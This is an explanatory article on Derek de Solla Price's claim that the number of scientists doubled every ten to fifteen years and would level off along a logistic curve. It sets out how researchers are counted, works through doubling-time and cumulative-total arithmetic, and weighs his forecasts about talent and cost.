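# The exponential growth of the scientific workforce and the prediction that it would level off

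## What counts as a scientist and how growth is measured

The scientific workforce is the part of the population that does research. Since the early 1960s, historians and statisticians of science have argued over whether the number of scientists can keep growing faster than the population. Much of the argument starts from the work of Derek de Solla Price (1922–1983), a British physicist who became a historian of science at Yale and helped found scientometrics, the statistical study of science. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) reported that scientific papers and scientific manpower had both doubled every ten to fifteen years for nearly three centuries. He argued that this growth was already reaching a limit in the most developed countries.

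The number of scientists cannot grow faster than the population forever, because scientists would eventually outnumber people. The dispute is about when the growth has to slow and whether it already has. Settling it requires counting scientists at several dates by one rule, but the rules in use differ on who counts as a scientist. A chemist who develops paints for a manufacturer, has no doctorate and has never published is a researcher in official statistics, but is left out of counts of doctorates or authors. An amateur astronomer with one published paper is included in counts of authors, but probably not in any others.

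A count that leaves out many scientists can still give the right growth rate, as long as it leaves out the same fraction every year. A change in that fraction would distort the measured rate.

### Heads, hours and degrees

Governments count researchers by surveying the firms, universities and institutes that do research. The common rules for these surveys date from June 1963, when national experts met the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in Frascati, Italy. The seventh edition of the rules, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It classifies people by the work they do, so a technician with only a secondary education who does a researcher's work counts as a researcher, and someone with a doctorate who runs instruments under another person's direction counts as a technician. Managers who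 plan the scientific side of a project also count as researchers, as do doctoral students who receive a salary or grant for their research.

Official counts therefore include the many researchers in industry who seldom publish. They omit people who do research outside institutions, countries that do not report, and the years before the surveys began. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) used OECD data for 47 countries, which together publish more than 90 per cent of the world's research papers.

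Statisticians can count researchers as heads or as full-time equivalents. A headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to research. A person's full-time equivalent is the hours they spend on research in a year divided by the hours in a normal working year. A full-time lecturer who spends 30 per cent of her time on research counts as one head but 0.3 of a full-time equivalent. Someone employed for half the year at 40 per cent of full time, who spends 60 per cent of that time on research, counts as 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The OECD caps each person's full-time equivalent at 1 and advises excluding anyone below 0.1, about twenty working days a year, from both counts. A headcount may include a professor twice if she does research at two institutions.

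The physicist and historian Gerald Holton observed that physicists range from the small-college teacher who fits research in around running a department to the full-time member of a large institute. As long as that mix stays the same, headcount and full-time equivalents grow at the same rate. But if a country with 100 full-time researchers hires 30 lecturers who each spend a third of their time on research, its headcount rises by 30 per cent and its full-time equivalent by 10 per cent. The closest official figure for comparing the number of scientists with population is researchers per million inhabitants. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one of the United Nations' development goals, defines this figure in full-time equivalents, following the Frascati rules.

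Doctorates are easier to count because universities record every degree. But the count includes the many people who leave research as soon as they graduate, and misses researchers without a doctorate. In *Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship* (1975), Price and Gürsey treated the American PhD as the institutional equivalent of publishing a first paper, and estimated that perhaps a quarter of people who reach that point go on publishing.

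Society membership lists and directories include only people who applied and met the society's entry rules. Knödlseder (2026), in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, warns that the International Astronomical Union's membership list contains inactive astronomers and that membership varies a good deal between countries. Some national reports on the profession cover only tenured staff or a handful of institutes.

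### Authors and papers

In *The Chicago lectures*, Price preferred to count authors, treating as a scientist anyone who had ever written, or helped to write, a paper in a scientific journal. Librarians have indexed and classified those journals for centuries, so scientists can be counted even for periods when no government counted them. The definition leaves out secret work and much of technology, where the result is a product or a patent. Price accepted the definition even though he admitted it was a little hard on Henry Cavendish and Leonardo da Vinci, who left research unpublished.

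Author counts include engineers, amateurs, journalists and managers who sign a paper, but miss scientists who publish nothing in the year of the count. Knödlseder found 59,940 people who signed an astronomy paper in 2025. To estimate the number of astronomers, he treated a person as active in every year between their first and last papers, provided no gap between papers exceeded ten years. He calculated that about 40 per cent of active astronomers publish nothing in a given year. Dividing 59,940 by 0.6 gives roughly 100,000 astronomers. The estimate falls to 86,900 if the permitted gap is five years and rises to 110,000 if it is fifteen.

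An index used to count scientists may itself grow, so that it covers a larger share of them. Price and Gürsey followed every author in a narrow alphabetical slice, from Pah to Palecek, of yearly indexes that covered more than 2,000 journals. The slice held 96 names in 1964 and 187 in 1970, a rise they estimated at about 10 per cent a year. They attributed 3 or 4 percentage points of that to journals the publisher had added to the index, and thought the true rate was nearer 7 per cent. Without this correction, the number of scientists would have seemed to double in seven years instead of ten.

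A database may also merge two people with the same name into one record, or split one person whose name has two spellings into two. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) checked by hand twenty random records of authors who did not publish every year. Thirteen clearly belonged to one person with no other record, two belonged to people who had other records, and five had names too common to be certain.

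Where nobody has counted authors, papers have to stand in for people. They include the work of everyone who publishes, however briefly, and miss everyone who does not. Tijssen and colleagues quote Price's dry remark that making such a measurement is much more convenient than determining what one has measured. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, state the link between papers and people as an identity:

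papers = authors × papers per author

The number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by the average output per author. This holds exactly if each paper carries one unit of credit, which its authors share equally (fractional counting). The growth rate of papers is then roughly the sum of the growth rates of authors and of output per author. A 5 per cent rise in papers could mean 5 per cent more authors with unchanged output, or 2 per cent more authors who each produce 3 per cent more. Papers therefore grow at the same rate as authors only while output per author stays constant.

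Whole counting, which credits every coauthor with a full paper, distorts comparisons of productivity over time. Suppose ten chemists each write two papers alone, then later work in pairs, with each pair writing four. The total stays at twenty papers, and fractional output stays at two per chemist. But each chemist's name now appears on four papers, so whole counting shows productivity doubling.

How strictly "scientist" is defined can affect the measured growth rate as well as the count. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Price's work put the doubling time of science at ten to fifteen years, or twenty if one counts only very good scientists.

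### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If the yearly rate is g (0.05 for 5 per cent), a workforce of N scientists becomes N × (1 + g)^t after t years. It has doubled when (1 + g)^t = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 4.7 per cent growth a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.0459, or about 15 years. At 7 per cent, it is 0.693 / 0.0677, or about 10 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage is quicker and gives nearly the same answers.

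Price gave a range of ten to fifteen years for the doubling time, and the difference between the two ends becomes very large over three centuries. Doubling every fifteen years gives 20 doublings, which multiply the starting number by about a million, while doubling every ten years gives 30, which multiply it by about a billion. Price put the whole increase at a factor of a little under a million, so the slower rate fits his long-run figure.

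Population growth is much slower than either. Knödlseder puts the world population at 4.9 billion in 1985 and about 8.3 billion now, which is growth of 1.3 per cent a year and a doubling time of a little over 50 years. A workforce that doubled every fifteen years would have grown more than sixfold over the same four decades, and its share of the population would have nearly quadrupled.

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage every year, even if that percentage is small. A workforce of 10,000 that gains 1,000 people every year grows linearly. Its growth rate falls from 10 per cent at first to 5 per cent once it has reached 20,000, and its doubling time keeps lengthening. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth makes a straight line and linear growth makes a curve that gradually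 flattens. The logistic curve, the S-shaped path on which Price expected science to level off, also looks almost straight on such a graph in its early stages.

### Stock, annual intake and cumulative total

"The number of scientists" can mean the number at work at a given time (the stock), the number who enter in a year (the annual intake), or the number who have entered since some starting date, including those who have since left or died (the cumulative total).

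Price roughly split growth of 7 per cent a year into a birth rate of 17 per cent and a death rate of 10 per cent, where an author's "death" means that he or she stops publishing. A hypothetical country with 1,000 scientists that has always grown at these rates gains 170 scientists and loses 100 in year 1, so it ends the year with 1,070. In year 2, 182 join and 107 leave. The intake then stays at 182 a year for the next ten years, while a tenth of the scientists still leave each year.

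| | Annual intake | Stock at year's end | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 170 | 1,070 | 2,599 |
| Year 2 | 182 | 1,145 | 2,780 |
| Growth in year 2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Year 12, after ten years of flat intake | 182 | 1,584 | 4,599 |
| Growth in year 12 | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% |

While growth is steady, the number of working scientists, the yearly intake and the cumulative total all grow at the same rate. If the number of working scientists grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction d leaves, the intake has to replace those who leave and supply the growth, so it equals (g + d) times the number at the start of the year. The cumulative total is the sum of all past intakes, each smaller than the next by a factor of 1 + g, which comes to (1 + g)/g times the latest intake. Because both multipliers are constant, a historian can measure the growth of the working population in such a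 period from doctorates, or from a list of everyone who ever published, and get the same doubling time.

Once growth slows, the multipliers change. The slowdown appears in the intake at once and in the stock over the following decades. The cumulative total can never fall. In year 12 of the example, growth measured by intake would have stopped, while the cumulative total would still give a doubling time of about seventeen years.

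Counts of doctorates measure how many people qualify over a period, while official counts of researchers measure how many are working at a given time. The 15.2 million author records that Ioannidis and colleagues found for 1996 to 2011 are a cumulative total, and 58 per cent of them show papers in only one year, so the number publishing in any single year was far smaller. Cumulative lists of journals also overstate how many are still being published, since Price estimated that two of every three journals ever founded had ceased publication.

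Price's most famous claim, that 80 to 90 per cent of all scientists in history were alive at the time, also relies on a cumulative total. The figure, from *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, follows from the doubling time. If the intake doubles every fifteen years and people live for forty-five years after they enter science, then seven-eighths of everyone who ever entered did so within the last three doublings and is still living. This share falls only when growth slows. As the reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted, steady doubling makes most scientists recent in every period, so the claim would have been about as true in 1800 as in 1960.

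## How Price counted journals, papers and scientists

Price first noticed the growth of science in the late 1940s, while he was teaching applied mathematics in Singapore. He took charge of the university's full set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* and began to read through it. Yagi, Badash and Beaver, three of his first students, recall in *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)* (1996) that he stacked the volumes by date and saw that the piles grew exponentially. Hardly anyone took an interest when he announced the discovery.

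Over the following decade, Price went from that pile to a claim about all the scientists in the world. He counted papers in two fields, then journals in every field, and worked out the number of scientists from the number of papers. These methods measure growth over a century or more fairly well, but they are poor at detecting a slowdown because most of his counts were running totals.

### Papers in two fields

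To measure growth, Price needed lists compiled by the same rules for decades. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) used *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new papers, to measure a broad field. He also studied a narrow one, the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra whose literature the mathematician Thomas Muir had catalogued back to 1693.

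Price gave every paper equal weight. He argued that this would not distort the growth rate as long as the mix of important and trivial papers stayed the same, though he seriously doubted that it had in earlier periods. He also warned that the borders of a field shift and that the delay between doing research and publishing it is unknown and varies.

Price added up all the physics abstracts published since 1 January 1900. The total grew almost perfectly exponentially between 1920 and 1937, and he estimated that it doubled every ten or eleven years. At that growth rate, physicists could have produced as many papers as the entire earlier literature in about sixteen years without publishing any faster. On balance, the world wars reduced the number of physics papers.

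Papers on determinants followed a different course. Apart from a few early ones, they began in about 1760, and the total then doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880, just over ten doublings. After that it grew linearly, as mathematicians published roughly as many papers each year as they had in 1880. Muir's catalogue ended in 1919 and Price's next source began in 1930, so he drew a line across the 1920s that he admitted was arbitrary. The First World War had no visible effect on the curve. During the Second, the field lost about three years' worth of papers. Because output was otherwise steady, this means mathematicians published roughly half as many papers during the war as they would have without it.

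Price considered several reasons for the change in 1880. The bibliographies might have become less complete, but he doubted that this could explain such a long stretch of linear growth. He preferred to compare research to exploration. In unknown territory every discovery prompts more, so growth is exponential, while in familiar territory people consolidate at a steady pace. The fields that the research front leaves behind stop attracting additional workers. He also suggested that the change might be partly an artifact of drawing a boundary around one part of a connected body of knowledge.

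On this account, one field can level off while science as a whole keeps growing, because newcomers enter other fields. The same reasoning applies to countries, and much of the later dispute over Price's forecast depends on it. Price cautioned against generalising from two examples but reported similar curves for British patents and for the membership of learned societies.

Price plotted running totals because, he wrote, adding up the years smooths the curve "without loss of accuracy". But this does lose some accuracy, because a total that starts in 1900 leaves out all earlier physics papers and so at first grows faster than the yearly output. If physicists had always published 6.5 per cent more papers each year, doubling their output every eleven years, a total begun in 1900 would still have been growing by about 9 per cent a year in 1920 and about 7 per cent in 1937. The yearly output of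 physics papers may therefore have doubled somewhat more slowly than Price's curve suggests. Muir's catalogue doesn't have this problem because it goes back to the beginning of its subject.

### Journals since the seventeenth century

In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Price turned from two fields to the whole of science. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665. By his count there were about 10 in 1750, 100 in 1800, 1,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1900, so the number doubled about every fifteen years. Journals of abstracts, which began in about 1830 because scientists could no longer read everything, multiplied at the same rate.

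According to Lehigh University's *Number of Journals*, an online exhibit that reproduces the graph, these figures count all journals founded by each date, including those that later closed. Including closed journals changes the long-run growth rate only slightly. Growing tenfold every fifty years, 10 journals in 1750 become 100,000 by 1950. If nearly all the journals founded by 1750 were still publishing then, but only a third of those founded by 1950 were, the number still publishing rose from about 10 to about 33,000, doubling every seventeen years instead of every fifteen. That total is also close to the 30,000 that Price used as an example in 1965.

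The count is a much less reliable guide to whether growth has begun to slow. If the number of journals founded each year had stayed constant from 1950, the total in 1960 would have been only 8 per cent below the exponential trend. On a logarithmic graph that runs from 10 to 100,000, that gap is less than a hundredth of the graph's height, which is too small to see.

Price knew that a very regular series can be suspect. Yagi and colleagues remember him taking differences between the entries in Babylonian astronomical tables and in a Greek table of refraction. The second differences were constant, which never happens with real measurements, and he concluded that the compilers had adjusted their numbers to fit a theory. Some of the regularity in a running total also comes from how it is calculated, since each point includes all the earlier ones.

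Another estimate of journal growth is far lower than Price's. INFLIBNET's *Different Models to Explain the Phenomena of Growth and Obsolescence of Literature*, a textbook chapter for Indian universities, describes a review that put the growth of scientific journals since the end of the eighteenth century at 1.85 per cent a year, a doubling time of 38 years. At that rate, the number of journals would have grown about 16-fold between 1800 and 1950, compared with 1,000-fold at Price's rate. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the 30,000 journals that existed in 1950, because it would require about 1,900 in 1800, when Price counted 100. The two estimates probably rest on different definitions of a journal.

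Price wrote in his 1965 paper that people had discovered exponential growth several times independently, and he referred readers to two librarians. E. Wyndham Hulme had used publication counts as a measure of civilisation in his 1922 Cambridge lectures, published in 1923. Fremont Rider had measured the growth of American research libraries in *The Scholar and the Future of the Research Library* (1944).

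Rider's rule was that such libraries double in size every sixteen years. Leach's *The Growth Rates of Major Academic Libraries* reports that Rider's averages for 1831 to 1938 varied with the age and type of institution. Ten men's colleges took 22 years to double their collections, ten universities founded before 1849 took 16, and ten younger universities took 9.5. Keyes Metcalf, who reviewed Rider's book, objected that Rider had overlooked the largest libraries. Those of Harvard, Yale and the New York Public Library had not quadrupled in the previous thirty-two years, as the rule predicted they would, and their percentage growth had been falling steadily. Rider replied that even a doubling every thirty or forty years would leave librarians with a staggering problem.

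Leach tested Rider's hypothesis against the growth of the 25 largest university libraries in the United States and Canada between 1963 and 1974. Harvard, the largest, grew by 2.25 per cent a year, a rate that would double its collection in 32 years. Yale grew by 2.8 per cent a year and Texas by 7.7 per cent. Toronto grew by 9.5 per cent a year until it reached about 3.5 million volumes, and by 3.7 per cent afterwards. Leach concluded that these figures discredited the hypothesis.

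Leach's figures discredit Rider's growth rate for individual libraries, but the rate held up rather well for the group. Together, the 25 collections grew from 56.9 million volumes to 90.6 million in eleven years, a doubling time of about sixteen years. The younger libraries made up for the slowing of the older ones. The comparison makes Rider's rate look slightly better than it should, because Leach chose the libraries that were largest at the end of the period, which favours those that had grown fast. Still, a total can keep growing at its old rate for some time after its largest members have slowed.

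### Why papers might breed papers

Price thought that growth so regular, through wars and revolutions, must have a cause within science. In 1965 he proposed that old papers give rise to new ones. He estimated that the average paper receives one citation a year and that a new paper cites about twelve earlier ones. Each existing paper then accounts for a twelfth of a new paper every year, so the literature grows by about 8 per cent a year. A paper's yearly citations stay nearly constant even as it becomes less useful. After ten years, any given author is half as likely to cite it, but there are twice as many new papers that might.

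The arithmetic is correct, but it would be correct at any growth rate. Every reference in one paper is a citation of another, so the number of new papers multiplied by the references in each must equal the number of existing papers multiplied by the citations each receives. If scientists wrote half as many new papers, with twelve references in each, the average existing paper would receive half a citation a year, and the same calculation would give growth of 4 per cent. Price's figures describe a literature that is growing by 8 per cent a year, but they are no reason to expect that growth to continue.

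### From papers to people

As early as 1951, Price supposed that the amount published in a field each year is proportional to the number of people doing research in it, and he reported that rough calculations confirmed this for recent years. Exponential growth in a field's total literature then meant that the field was attracting workers in proportion to its activity, while linear growth meant that its workforce had stopped growing. He predicted that, barring wars and other disturbances, the number of research physicists needed in twenty years would be a little under four times the number in 1951.

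In *Science Since Babylon*, Price related the number of papers to the number of scientists using a pattern that the statistician Alfred Lotka had published in 1926. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors who write N papers is proportional to 1/N². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three, 6 with four and 1 with ten. The average is about three papers per author. He therefore expected the number of scientists to grow as fast as the number of papers.

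The average number of papers per author rises slowly with the number of authors, because the most productive author in a larger group is expected to have written more papers. The average is the sum of 1/N divided by the sum of 1/N², with both sums running from 1 to the output of the most productive author. The second sum levels off near 1.64, while the first keeps growing slowly. Among 1,000 authors who follow the law, the expected number with N papers drops below one at about 25 papers, and the average is 2.4. Among 10,000 authors the average is 3.0, which is Price's figure. Among a million, the most productive would have nearly 800 papers and the average would be 4.4.

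When the number of authors grows a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million, the number of papers therefore grows about 1,900-fold, which is ten doublings of authors and nearly eleven of papers. If papers double every fifteen years, authors double every sixteen to seventeen years. Treating the two rates as equal is a small error for a count that covers centuries. The larger risk is that publication habits change, so that the law no longer holds in the same form.

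Price later wrote, in 1965, that about half of all papers come from the most productive authors, a group as large as the square root of the total number of authors. By this rule, in a country with a million publishing scientists, 1,000 of them write half the papers. Under Lotka's law, it would take about 29,000. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly thirty, although Price regarded the various formulas for productivity as reasonable approximations to one another.

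The choice of formula affects how fast the core of science appears to grow. If the number of authors doubles every ten years, a group the size of its square root doubles every twenty. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books gave the same twenty-year doubling time for very good scientists. Under Lotka's law, however, the productive core would grow almost as fast as the total number of authors.

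Lotka's law also gives a cumulative total of authors, not the number still active. At Price's yearly rates of 17 per cent for entry and 10 per cent for exit, 7/17 of all authors to date, or 41 per cent, are still publishing. If the exit rate fell to 5 per cent while growth remained at 7 per cent, the share would eventually rise to 7/12, or 58 per cent. Relative to the cumulative total, the number of active authors would have risen by about 40 per cent, or half a doubling. Over two centuries that would hardly change the average growth rate, but over twenty years it could hide a slowdown or create the appearance of one.

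### Direct counts and differences between countries

Price also had some counts of people, which do not depend on Lotka's law. He used the number of entries in successive editions of the biographical directory *American Men of Science* and employment in the electrical industry. Both grew exponentially, but neither reliably measures the number of researchers. A directory's editors can change their standards for inclusion between editions, and an electrical company employs many more assemblers and clerks than scientists.

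Better support came from Japan. Eri Yagi, then a physics student in Tokyo, read the 1951 paper and applied its method to the total number of people who had received science doctorates from Japanese universities between 1898 and 1957, and to the membership of the country's Physico-Mathematical Society from 1877 to 1945. Nearly all her curves were exponential, with doubling times of ten to fifteen years. Price invited her to Yale when he saw the results. Her evidence is valuable because Japan built its universities and societies much later than Europe, and because she counted people directly. But the doctorate figures were again a running total, and they started near zero, which makes early growth look fast.

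Science grew faster in countries that had started later. In *Science Since Babylon*, Price estimated that it doubled every fifteen years in Europe, every ten in the United States, every seven in Russia and every five in China.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year | Increase in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 15 years | 4.7% | 4-fold |
| United States | 10 years | 7.2% | 8-fold |
| Russia | 7 years | 10.4% | about 20-fold |
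| China | 5 years | 14.9% | 64-fold |

At these rates, if China had a tenth as many scientists as the United States, it would catch up in about 33 years. The United States would need a century to close the same tenfold gap with Europe. The Chinese rate is weak evidence of how fast a large workforce can grow, because it was measured over a very short period from a very low base, and a few new institutes can double a small workforce.

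These national rates could not all last if the world total was to keep doubling every fifteen years. When regions grow at different constant rates, the fastest make up a rising share of the total, so the total's growth rate rises. Two regions of equal size, one doubling every fifteen years and the other every ten, together grow by 6 per cent in the first year, and the rate then climbs towards 7.2 per cent. Price's figures therefore gave a reason to expect national slowdowns even without a limit on science as a whole. Rider's libraries had followed the same pattern, growing fastest when young and slowing as they became large.

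### The share of all scientists who are alive now

Price's claim that 80 to 90 per cent of all scientists in history are still alive needs no count of scientists at all. It requires only a doubling time, T, and the number of years that a scientist lives after entering the profession, L. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every T years, it was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/T) L years ago, and only those who entered after that date are alive. So:

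share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

With L = 45, a doubling time of ten years gives 96 per cent, fifteen years gives seven-eighths, and twenty years gives 79 per cent. Price's range of 80 to 90 per cent corresponds to doubling times of about nineteen to thirteen and a half years.

The formula contains no date, so the share stays constant as long as growth is steady. The share includes people who have retired or left research, so it is much higher than the 41 per cent of authors who are still publishing at Price's rates.

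A slowdown lowers the share only gradually. Suppose the yearly intake of scientists had doubled every fifteen years for centuries and then stayed constant. The share alive would start at 87.5 per cent and fall to 85 per cent after fifteen years, 79 per cent after thirty and 68 per cent after forty-five. The saying would therefore still be very nearly true thirty years after recruitment stopped growing.

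A modern recalculation, Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, has the same limitation. He used doctorates awarded between 1900 and 2012 in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. He assumed that scientists receive their doctorate at 27 and die at 80, which meant that those who graduated from 1959 onwards were still alive. They made up 90 per cent of the total. For most of the countries, his figures went back only to 1999, so he estimated the earlier ones by drawing a straight line back to the first doctorate.

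Gastfriend also found that the doubling time had lengthened to about eighteen years since 1961. With L = 53 and T = 18, the formula gives 87 per cent, or 88 if everyone who qualified before 1900 is left out, as he did. His 90 per cent is about what steady growth would produce. But if the intake had stopped growing fifteen years before his count, the formula's result would be less than two percentage points lower, a difference well within the uncertainty of his assumptions.

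## The argument that growth must level off

Price's running totals could hardly have revealed a slowdown that was only ten years old, so he argued mainly from how large science had already become. By the early 1960s, trained scientific workers made up about 2 per cent of the American labour force, a share that could grow about fiftyfold at most. Research and development took about the same share of gross national product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. The New York Review of Books gave both figures in its June 1963 review of *Little Science, Big Science*.

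### Running out of people

The best-known version of the argument is on page 19 of that book, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*. Science had already grown by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. Price wrote that two more would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" and cost twice as much money as there was. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

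A rise of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, takes 6.6 doublings. At Price's rates, that is 66 years if science doubles every ten years and 100 years if it doubles every fifteen.

The joke's arithmetic is slightly off. A hundred times 2 per cent of the labour force is two scientists per worker. If four people in ten work, that is 0.8 scientists per person, not counting dogs. Reaching two per person would take another 1.3 doublings, or 13 years at the American rate, which is still within a century. Such errors do not undermine the argument, because a quantity that doubles every ten years quickly makes up a large difference. The real limit also comes sooner than the joke implies. If the labour force stayed constant, every American worker would be a scientist after 5.6 doublings, 56 to 85 years after 1963.

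Price had accounted for growth in the rest of society two years earlier, in a chapter called "Diseases of Science". The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon*, a summary of the book with extracts, includes his estimate that American science grew eightfold in the time that everything else in the country doubled. Science's share of national life therefore quadrupled every thirty years. Starting from 2 per cent, it would reach 8 per cent after one generation, 32 per cent after two, and 100 per cent after about 85 years. The same chapter has an earlier form of the joke, in which the whole world would have dozens of scientists for every person and dog in a couple of centuries.

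So growth had to slow sometime in the following century, at least in the United States. But the slowdown could begin at 3 per cent of the labour force or at 30, which are more than three doublings apart. To estimate when it would begin, Price needed to assume something about the shape of the curve.

### The logistic curve and its timetable

He chose the logistic curve, which biologists used for fruit flies in a bottle. The flies multiply freely while they are few, then more slowly as food and space run short. On this curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room that remains. A population at a tenth of its ceiling grows at nine-tenths of its unrestricted rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at half its unrestricted rate.

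In a footnote to *Science Since Babylon*, Price set the logistic curve beside the exponential it resembles at first:

logistic: y = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

exponential: e^x

Here y is the size of the workforce as a fraction of its ceiling, and x is time, with x = 0 when the workforce reaches half the ceiling. One unit of x is 1.44 doubling times, because e^x doubles whenever x rises by ln 2, or 0.693. Price thought science doubled every 10 years in the United States and every 15 in Europe, so one unit is about 14 years for the United States and 22 for Europe.

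| x | Logistic, y | Exponential, e^x | Shortfall | Yearly growth, United States | Years after x = −2, United States | Years after x = −2, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2% | 7.0% | −29 | −43 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 12% | 6.3% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.368 | 27% | 5.2% | 14 | 22 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% | 3.5% | 29 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.718 | 73% | 1.9% | 43 | 65 |
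| 2 | 0.881 | 7.389 | 88% | 0.8% | 58 | 87 |

At x = −2 the logistic curve is 12 per cent below the exponential, which is about the smallest gap anyone would notice in real counts. At x = 0 it is 50 per cent below. These points are 2 units of x apart, or 2/0.693 = 2.9 doublings, which is about 30 years for the United States and 43 for Europe.

The shortfall in the table always equals y. Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1/(1 + e^x), which equals 1 − y, so a workforce at 12 per cent of its ceiling is 12 per cent below its old trend. This is why Price could say that the length of the transition does not depend on the ceiling. With a ceiling ten times higher, the transition comes later but lasts just as long.

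The figure of three doublings depends on when the shortfall is first detected. If a statistician could detect it earlier, at 5 per cent, the midpoint would still be 4.2 doublings away, which is 42 years in the United States and 64 in Europe.

The midpoint is also much milder than Price's language suggests. American science would still be growing by 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in twenty years if sustained. It would be adding more people each year than ever before, because the yearly gain on a logistic curve peaks at the midpoint. The only sign of trouble would be a falling percentage growth rate, though the workforce could double only once more after that point.

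### What Price forecast, and for which countries

In 1961, Price estimated that the United States was about halfway to its ceiling for scientific manpower. In 1963 he was more tentative. The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes his suggestion that it was "just possible" that the first 250 years had been the adolescence of science, in which it outgrew its clothes every half century. He added that perhaps it had now reached adult size and was about to stop growing.

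In 1965 Price gave dates for his prediction. He wrote that manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of the old trend since about 1950, though recovery from the Second World War had masked this at first. He allowed three doubling periods from 1950, or 30 to 45 years, before what he called "virtual breakdown", which puts it between 1980 and 1995. He thought the leading countries were already a third to a half of the way through that interval.

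Price thought the developing countries were growing fast enough for world science to keep doubling at its "habitual" rate even as the countries that had led it stagnated. No great country would then hold anywhere near an absolute majority of the world's science. In *The Chicago lectures*, he said the same of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose place in world science would shrink automatically as their growth slowed. He called this the problem of the over-developed countries.

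Later summaries tend to drop this distinction. The Portal Wiki reports a prediction that scientific growth would level off through saturation but doesn't mention developing countries. The sociologist Robert K. Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to the 1986 edition of Price's book, wrote of "the inevitable saturation of science". Price is partly responsible for the confusion, because his jokes about people and dogs are about science in general and he made the exception for developing countries in a short conference paper.

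For the exception to hold, the number of scientists in those countries would have to grow very fast. Suppose the leading countries employ 80 per cent of the world's scientists and their growth slows to 2 per cent a year. For the world total to keep growing at 4.7 per cent a year, which doubles it every fifteen years, the number of scientists in the other countries must at first grow by 15.5 per cent a year. That is slightly faster than the rate Price had estimated for China, the fastest on his list. The required rate then falls as these countries make up more of the total.

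The forecasts of 1961 and 1965 also disagree with each other. If "halfway" in 1961 meant half the ceiling, the ceiling was about 4 per cent of the American labour force, and the shortfall should have reached 12 per cent in the early 1930s. If the shortfall instead reached 12 per cent in 1950, the United States was at only a quarter of its ceiling in 1963, the ceiling would be about 8 per cent of the labour force, and the midpoint would arrive in 1979. The later forecast thus doubled the ceiling and delayed the midpoint by eighteen years, although Price had only four more years of data.

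### Talent, cost and discoveries

A country would run short of able people or money long before it ran short of people altogether. In Chicago, Price said that the most advanced countries already struggled to find highly talented scientists and that the cost of employing them was rising rapidly.

His argument about talent assumes that only a limited number of people can do research well. As a country recruits more scientists, it has to take people of lower ability, so the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total. He estimated that it grows as the square root of the total, so a hundred times as many scientists would include only ten times as many good ones. He also estimated that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Doubling the number of scientists would therefore double the cost of each one and quadruple the total cost.

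Together, these rules mean that a country that wants three times as many good scientists needs nine times as many scientists overall and must spend 81 times as much. According to the New York Review of Books, Price concluded that this would take more than double the American gross national product. The reviewer puts research spending at 2 per cent of the national product, but 81 times that is only 1.6 times the national product. Price's conclusion requires a starting share of about 2.5 per cent. Bernal and Mackay (1966), in *Towards a Science of Science*, put the share at 3.2 per cent for 1965, or 21 billion dollars, which would raise the required spending to 2.6 times the national product.

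The British scientists John Desmond Bernal and Alan Mackay gave their paper as a lecture in Warsaw in August 1965. They accepted Price's conclusion that the trends could not continue unchanged for much longer, and their own reason was the growth in spending. American spending on research and development had risen by 13 per cent a year for thirteen years, doubling every 5.6 years, and federal spending had recently been doubling every four years. They listed the coming cutback as the first practical reason for a science of science, because governments would have to choose between expensive projects and had no criteria for choosing.

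Their figures fit Price's rule about cost rather well. Under that rule, if the number of American scientists doubled every ten years, spending should have doubled every five. At that pace, money would run out before people. If national product grew by 5 per cent a year and research spending by 13 per cent, research would absorb the entire national product after 47 years.

But the fit does not show that having more scientists raises the cost of each one. Wages, prices and demand for large equipment were all rising in the same years. Bernal and Mackay complained of a "Pyramid-building syndrome" in science and compared military research to the building of Dreadnoughts, the battleships that European powers raced to build before the First World War. Governments in an arms race can drive up the cost per scientist without hiring anyone, and can later bring it down again.

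The square-root rule for talent matters even more. If good scientists were a constant fraction of the total, tripling them would take three times as many scientists and nine times the money. At the 1965 share, that would be 29 per cent of the national product, which is still far more than any country would pay but a ninth of what the square-root rule implies. Price based the rule on the distribution of papers among authors, but Lotka's law, which he also used, gives a productive core that grows almost as fast as the total number of authors.

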